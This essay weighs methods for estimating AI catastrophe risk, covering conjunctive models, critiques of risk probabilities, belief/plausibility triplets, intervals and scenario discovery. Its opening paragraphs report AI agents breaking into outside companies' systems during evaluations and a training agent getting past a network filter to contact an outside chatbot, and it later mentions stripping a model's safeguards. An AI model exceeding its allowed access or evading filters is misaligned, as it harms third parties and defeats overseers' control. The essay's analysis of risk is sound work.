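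AI companies had their own warnings in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

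These pauses are evidence against the most extreme version of sleepwalking, in which companies carry on as if nothing had happened, but they don't show that the response worked. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The second pause could mean that the company was taking warnings more seriously, that its first response was inadequate, or both.

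The pauses also happened within a few months of each other, after similar incidents, at two competing companies under intense public attention, so it would be a mistake to count them as several independent successes. The companies themselves are the main source for what they stopped and why. Because somebody noticed these incidents, they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a system that hid its behaviour. A company also gives up much less by pausing for a few weeks than by abandoning a profitable technology.

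In the rescue model, the pauses are mainly evidence about whether anyone acts on a warning, which had a probability of 40% in the hard world. If a modeler doubled that to 80% because of the pauses, the chance of a successful rescue in the hard world would rise from 10% to 20%, and the overall risk would fall from 24.5% to 22%. The pauses provide little evidence about the other two probabilities, that the warning comes in time and that the action works, so both would stay at 50%.

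## Can the decisive assumptions be found without trusting the probabilities?

Nobody has measured any of Carlsmith's six probabilities, or the chance that people will act on a warning about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on numbers like these. If they are right, a ranking of assumptions calculated from the same numbers may be worthless too.

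### Ranking guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that past cases can't justify an estimate of AI extinction risk to a skeptic. AI extinction has no reference class, meaning a set of similar events from which to take a frequency. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but we can learn little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent AI.

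A reliable theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin global agriculture. But nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.

That leaves the forecaster's track record, which may not carry over from elections to AI and barely shows whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. They forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting a better logarithmic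 score, or about a trillion for a better Brier score.

Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. But nobody has even 1,000 settled questions that resemble AI extinction.

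This objection is especially damaging for conjunctive models. The ranking of premises in Carlsmith's model just sorts his guesses from lowest to highest, so premises 3 and 5 rank first. Someone who gave premise 1 a probability of 30% and premise 3 a probability of 90% would find a different decisive assumption, and no record of past cases could show who was right.

### What a model can show with poor inputs

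Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are unreliable, but they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander, who defends the practice, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful.

One reader replied under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that unreliable estimates are also a poor basis for reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about probabilities. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't lower the risk. A government that leaves AI alone is still assuming the risk is too small to justify restrictions.

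Some of a model's results don't depend on trusting anyone's probabilities. Whether a premise is a gateway depends only on the diagram. You can also use a model to work out what a forecast implies about its premises. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's six steps but puts the risk from his scenario below 1% must give at least one premise a conditional probability below about 46%, because six probabilities of 46.4% multiply to 1%. A critic can then ask which premise that is and why its probability is so low.

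### Belief and plausibility

Other methods try to represent ignorance instead of hiding it in a single probability. Lohn (2026) introduces one in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, using the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and must judge how likely the next roll is to show a star.

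You know of only one star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, or 17%, which Lohn calls Belief. You know that two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. If you assume the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, you might put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides and would disappear if you looked at them.

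Lohn writes the same information as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. These ideas come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two. Forecasters with very different probabilities could therefore agree about part of the evidence. A skeptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, while a worried person with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would put it at 25%. Both have the same Belief in catastrophe, but they disagree about how much evidence there is against it and how much they don't know.

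The conversion is sensitive to small changes when ignorance is high, though. Moving 0.001 from ignorance to certainty of catastrophe would double the worried person's probability to 50%.

Triplets could still help a modeler choose what to research. Suppose two premises each have a probability of 50%, but one has the triplet [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the other [0.05, 0.05, 0.9]. If they played the same role in the model, the usual measures would give both the same score. But researching the second is more likely to change the forecast, because there is so little evidence about it.

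Combining experts is harder. Lohn imagines two, who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each judgment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If each is instead certain of no catastrophe to a degree of 85% and 80%, their judgments conflict:

(0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the remaining numbers until they add up to 1.

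| How the analyst treats the two experts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance (either rule) | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe (Yager) | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe (Dempster) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| As in the row above, but each expert is only 30% reliable (Dempster) | 7.8% | 58% |
| Both are 30% reliable and judge the same evidence (logarithmic pooling) | 5.2% | 75% |

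The last row matters because Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that the experts are independent. If both experts have read the same articles, either rule counts those articles twice. Logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging, avoids this double counting.

The rules can also give absurd results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both consider possible.

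Lohn acknowledges that such paradoxes exist and that the inputs are still subjective. Experts may judge Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probability, because they have had less practice. The method therefore doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, although it does require experts to state how much of an estimate rests on evidence. It also doesn't produce a single number to weigh against the cost of a policy, so a government couldn't work out how much to spend from a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

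### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval probability consists of a lowest and a highest value, with no claim about which values in between are more likely. Intervals can show whether the ranking of assumptions depends on the exact probabilities guessed.

Suppose each of Carlsmith's probabilities could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. Premises 3 and 5 then range from 30% to 50%, premises 1 and 4 from 55% to 75%, premise 2 from 70% to 90%, and premise 6 from 85% to 100%. The product of all six ranges from 1.6% to 12.7%.

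The forecast therefore varies almost eightfold, but part of the ranking doesn't change. Ranking by the derivative puts the least probable premise first, so a premise stays decisive over the whole range if its highest value is below the lowest value of every other premise. Premises 3 and 5 can't exceed 50%, and no other premise can fall below 55%, so these two always rank above the other four. We can't tell from the intervals which of the two comes first.

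This result holds as long as each probability is off by less than 12.5 points. With errors of up to 15 points, premise 3 could be as high as 55% and premise 1 as low as 50%, which would reverse their order. Carlsmith's own range of 1% to 40% is much wider, so allowing for errors of only 10 points may be too little.

Intervals can also guide a decision. If a government will adopt a safeguard only when the risk exceeds 10%, the range from 1.6% to 12.7% is too wide to decide on. But if research showed that the probability of premise 3 was no higher than 39%, the risk would stay below 10% wherever the other five probabilities lay in their ranges, and the government could decide against the safeguard without a precise forecast.

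This analysis treats the ranges as conditional probabilities. If they were marginal probabilities and nobody knew how the premises were related, the Fréchet bounds would allow any forecast from 0 to 50%. Intervals alone also don't give the probability that the risk exceeds 10%, because that requires weighting the values inside them. The modeler still has to guess the endpoints, and making them too narrow can make a fragile ranking look robust.

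### Scenario discovery

Engineers and planners often have a computer model but no agreed probabilities for its inputs. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe robust decision making, an approach for such cases that doesn't start from a best-estimate forecast. One of its tools is scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert introduced in 2010. It works as follows:

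1. The analyst chooses a plan and defines a bad result, such as a cost above some limit.
2. The analyst sets a range for each uncertain input and runs the model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations.
3. The computer marks each run as good or bad.
4. An algorithm searches for a "box", a short list of conditions that most of the bad runs meet and most of the good runs don't.

A common algorithm for the last step is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. It begins with a box that contains every run. It then cuts off a thin slice at one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most improves the box, and repeats. The analyst chooses among the resulting boxes using two measures:

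Coverage = bad runs inside the box / all bad runs

Density = bad runs inside the box / all runs inside the box

High coverage means that most of the bad results meet the conditions, and high density means that few good results also meet them. Shrinking the box usually raises density and lowers coverage. Lempert (2020) adds interpretability as a third aim, since people struggle to plan around a long list of conditions.

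Bryant and Lempert's example was 25×25, a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its energy from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know which conditions would make it expensive. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on their data, which has nine uncertain inputs and 882 runs, 89 of them with high costs.

| Conditions in the box | Runs in the box | High-cost runs in the box | Coverage | Density |
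|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Three | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| Four | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Six | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

The three conditions together account for about three-quarters of the high-cost runs: biomass is scarce, extra biomass is expensive once the normal supply runs out, and demand falls little when prices rise. The analyst dropped the fourth condition, which concerns the cost of making fuel from cellulose, the tough material in plants, because such a small improvement had about a 16% chance of arising by luck. This kind of check is important because PRIM tends to overfit, meaning it can pick up accidental patterns in the runs. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) warns of this tendency. The software found no second box that explained the other 21 high-cost runs.

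The analysis thus reduces nine uncertain inputs to three decisive ones without anyone estimating probabilities. The 72% density means that 72% of the computer runs meeting the three conditions had high costs. That share depends on how the analyst chose the runs, so it is not the probability of high costs under those conditions.

*The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty* points out that most such studies try to be neutral by varying every input evenly and independently. This is itself an assumption about probability, and it can bias which inputs look most important. In the energy example, the three conditions cover about 37%, 45% and 56% of their inputs' ranges. If the conditions are independent, all three should hold in about 9% of runs, close to the actual 11%. With the strongest possible correlation, all three would hold in about 37%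 of runs.

Scenario discovery can also identify what to monitor. For a 2012 study of the Colorado River, the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation simulated 23,508 futures. Lake Mead was likely to fall too low if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The Bureau then tested plans that added water-saving measures when lake levels or recent flows fell below set limits. Such plans can respond to a drought that no one predicted.

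In Carlsmith's model of AI risk, only one of the 64 combinations of six yes-or-no premises leads to catastrophe, so the algorithm would just return his list of premises. SaferAI's cyberattack models are more promising because their inputs are ranges, which an analyst could search for the conditions under which annual damage more than doubles. The results would still depend on the models' structure.

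### Scenarios without a model

Scenario planners can work without a computer model. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five possible futures. Progress stalls in "The Plateau", and a few companies dominate in "Big AI". The other three are diplomacy after a major incident, an arms race between the United States and China, and a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is, and each has more than one ending.

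The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the scenarios, began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions. It kept nine, including automated AI research, a reliable alignment method and an international safety agreement. Treating each as yes or no gave 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with feedback from 20 experts. It considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously.

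The team still relied on judgments about probability when it discarded combinations. For example, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without that automation. That judgment removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The team also left out the combination of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, and no large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. A future's absence therefore doesn't show that the team thought it improbable.

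The team's way of choosing parameters also makes correlation hard to see. It wanted the nine parameters to be as causally independent as possible, so it set aside "upstream" factors that are shared causes, such as a public backlash or a Chinese move against Taiwan. The team notes that a backlash could both slow AI development and make a safety agreement more likely. Scenario discovery can at least test which inputs separate good results from bad ones, whereas this team chose the important parameters before it wrote the scenarios.

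Scenarios without likelihoods are also hard to prove wrong. If AI progress doesn't stall, that wouldn't refute a report that listed "The Plateau" as one possible future, but it would lower the score of a forecaster who had given it a 60% chance.

No method can find a decisive assumption that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers this the central problem in assessing AI risk, and proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each one's likelihood and cost. American insurers already estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Keeping the groups separate stops the writers from judging their own scenarios, but the underwriters would have no more data on AI catastrophes than anyone else.

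Policymakers can sometimes avoid estimating likelihoods by choosing a policy that works in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the extinction risk were negligible. The reader who replied to them adds that a policy should also help if the risk is high. But Convergence Analysis observes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and then somebody has to decide which scenarios are more likely.

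"The Plateau" illustrates this problem with two endings for open-weight models. In the first, the models keep AI cheap and widely available. In the second, a research group removes a powerful model's safeguards, and criminals use the unrestricted versions for a wave of cyberattacks. Restricting open-weight models would do harm in the first ending but help in the second. A policymaker can learn from the scenarios to ask whether the safeguards will hold, but can't learn how likely they must be to fail before a restriction would do more good than harm.
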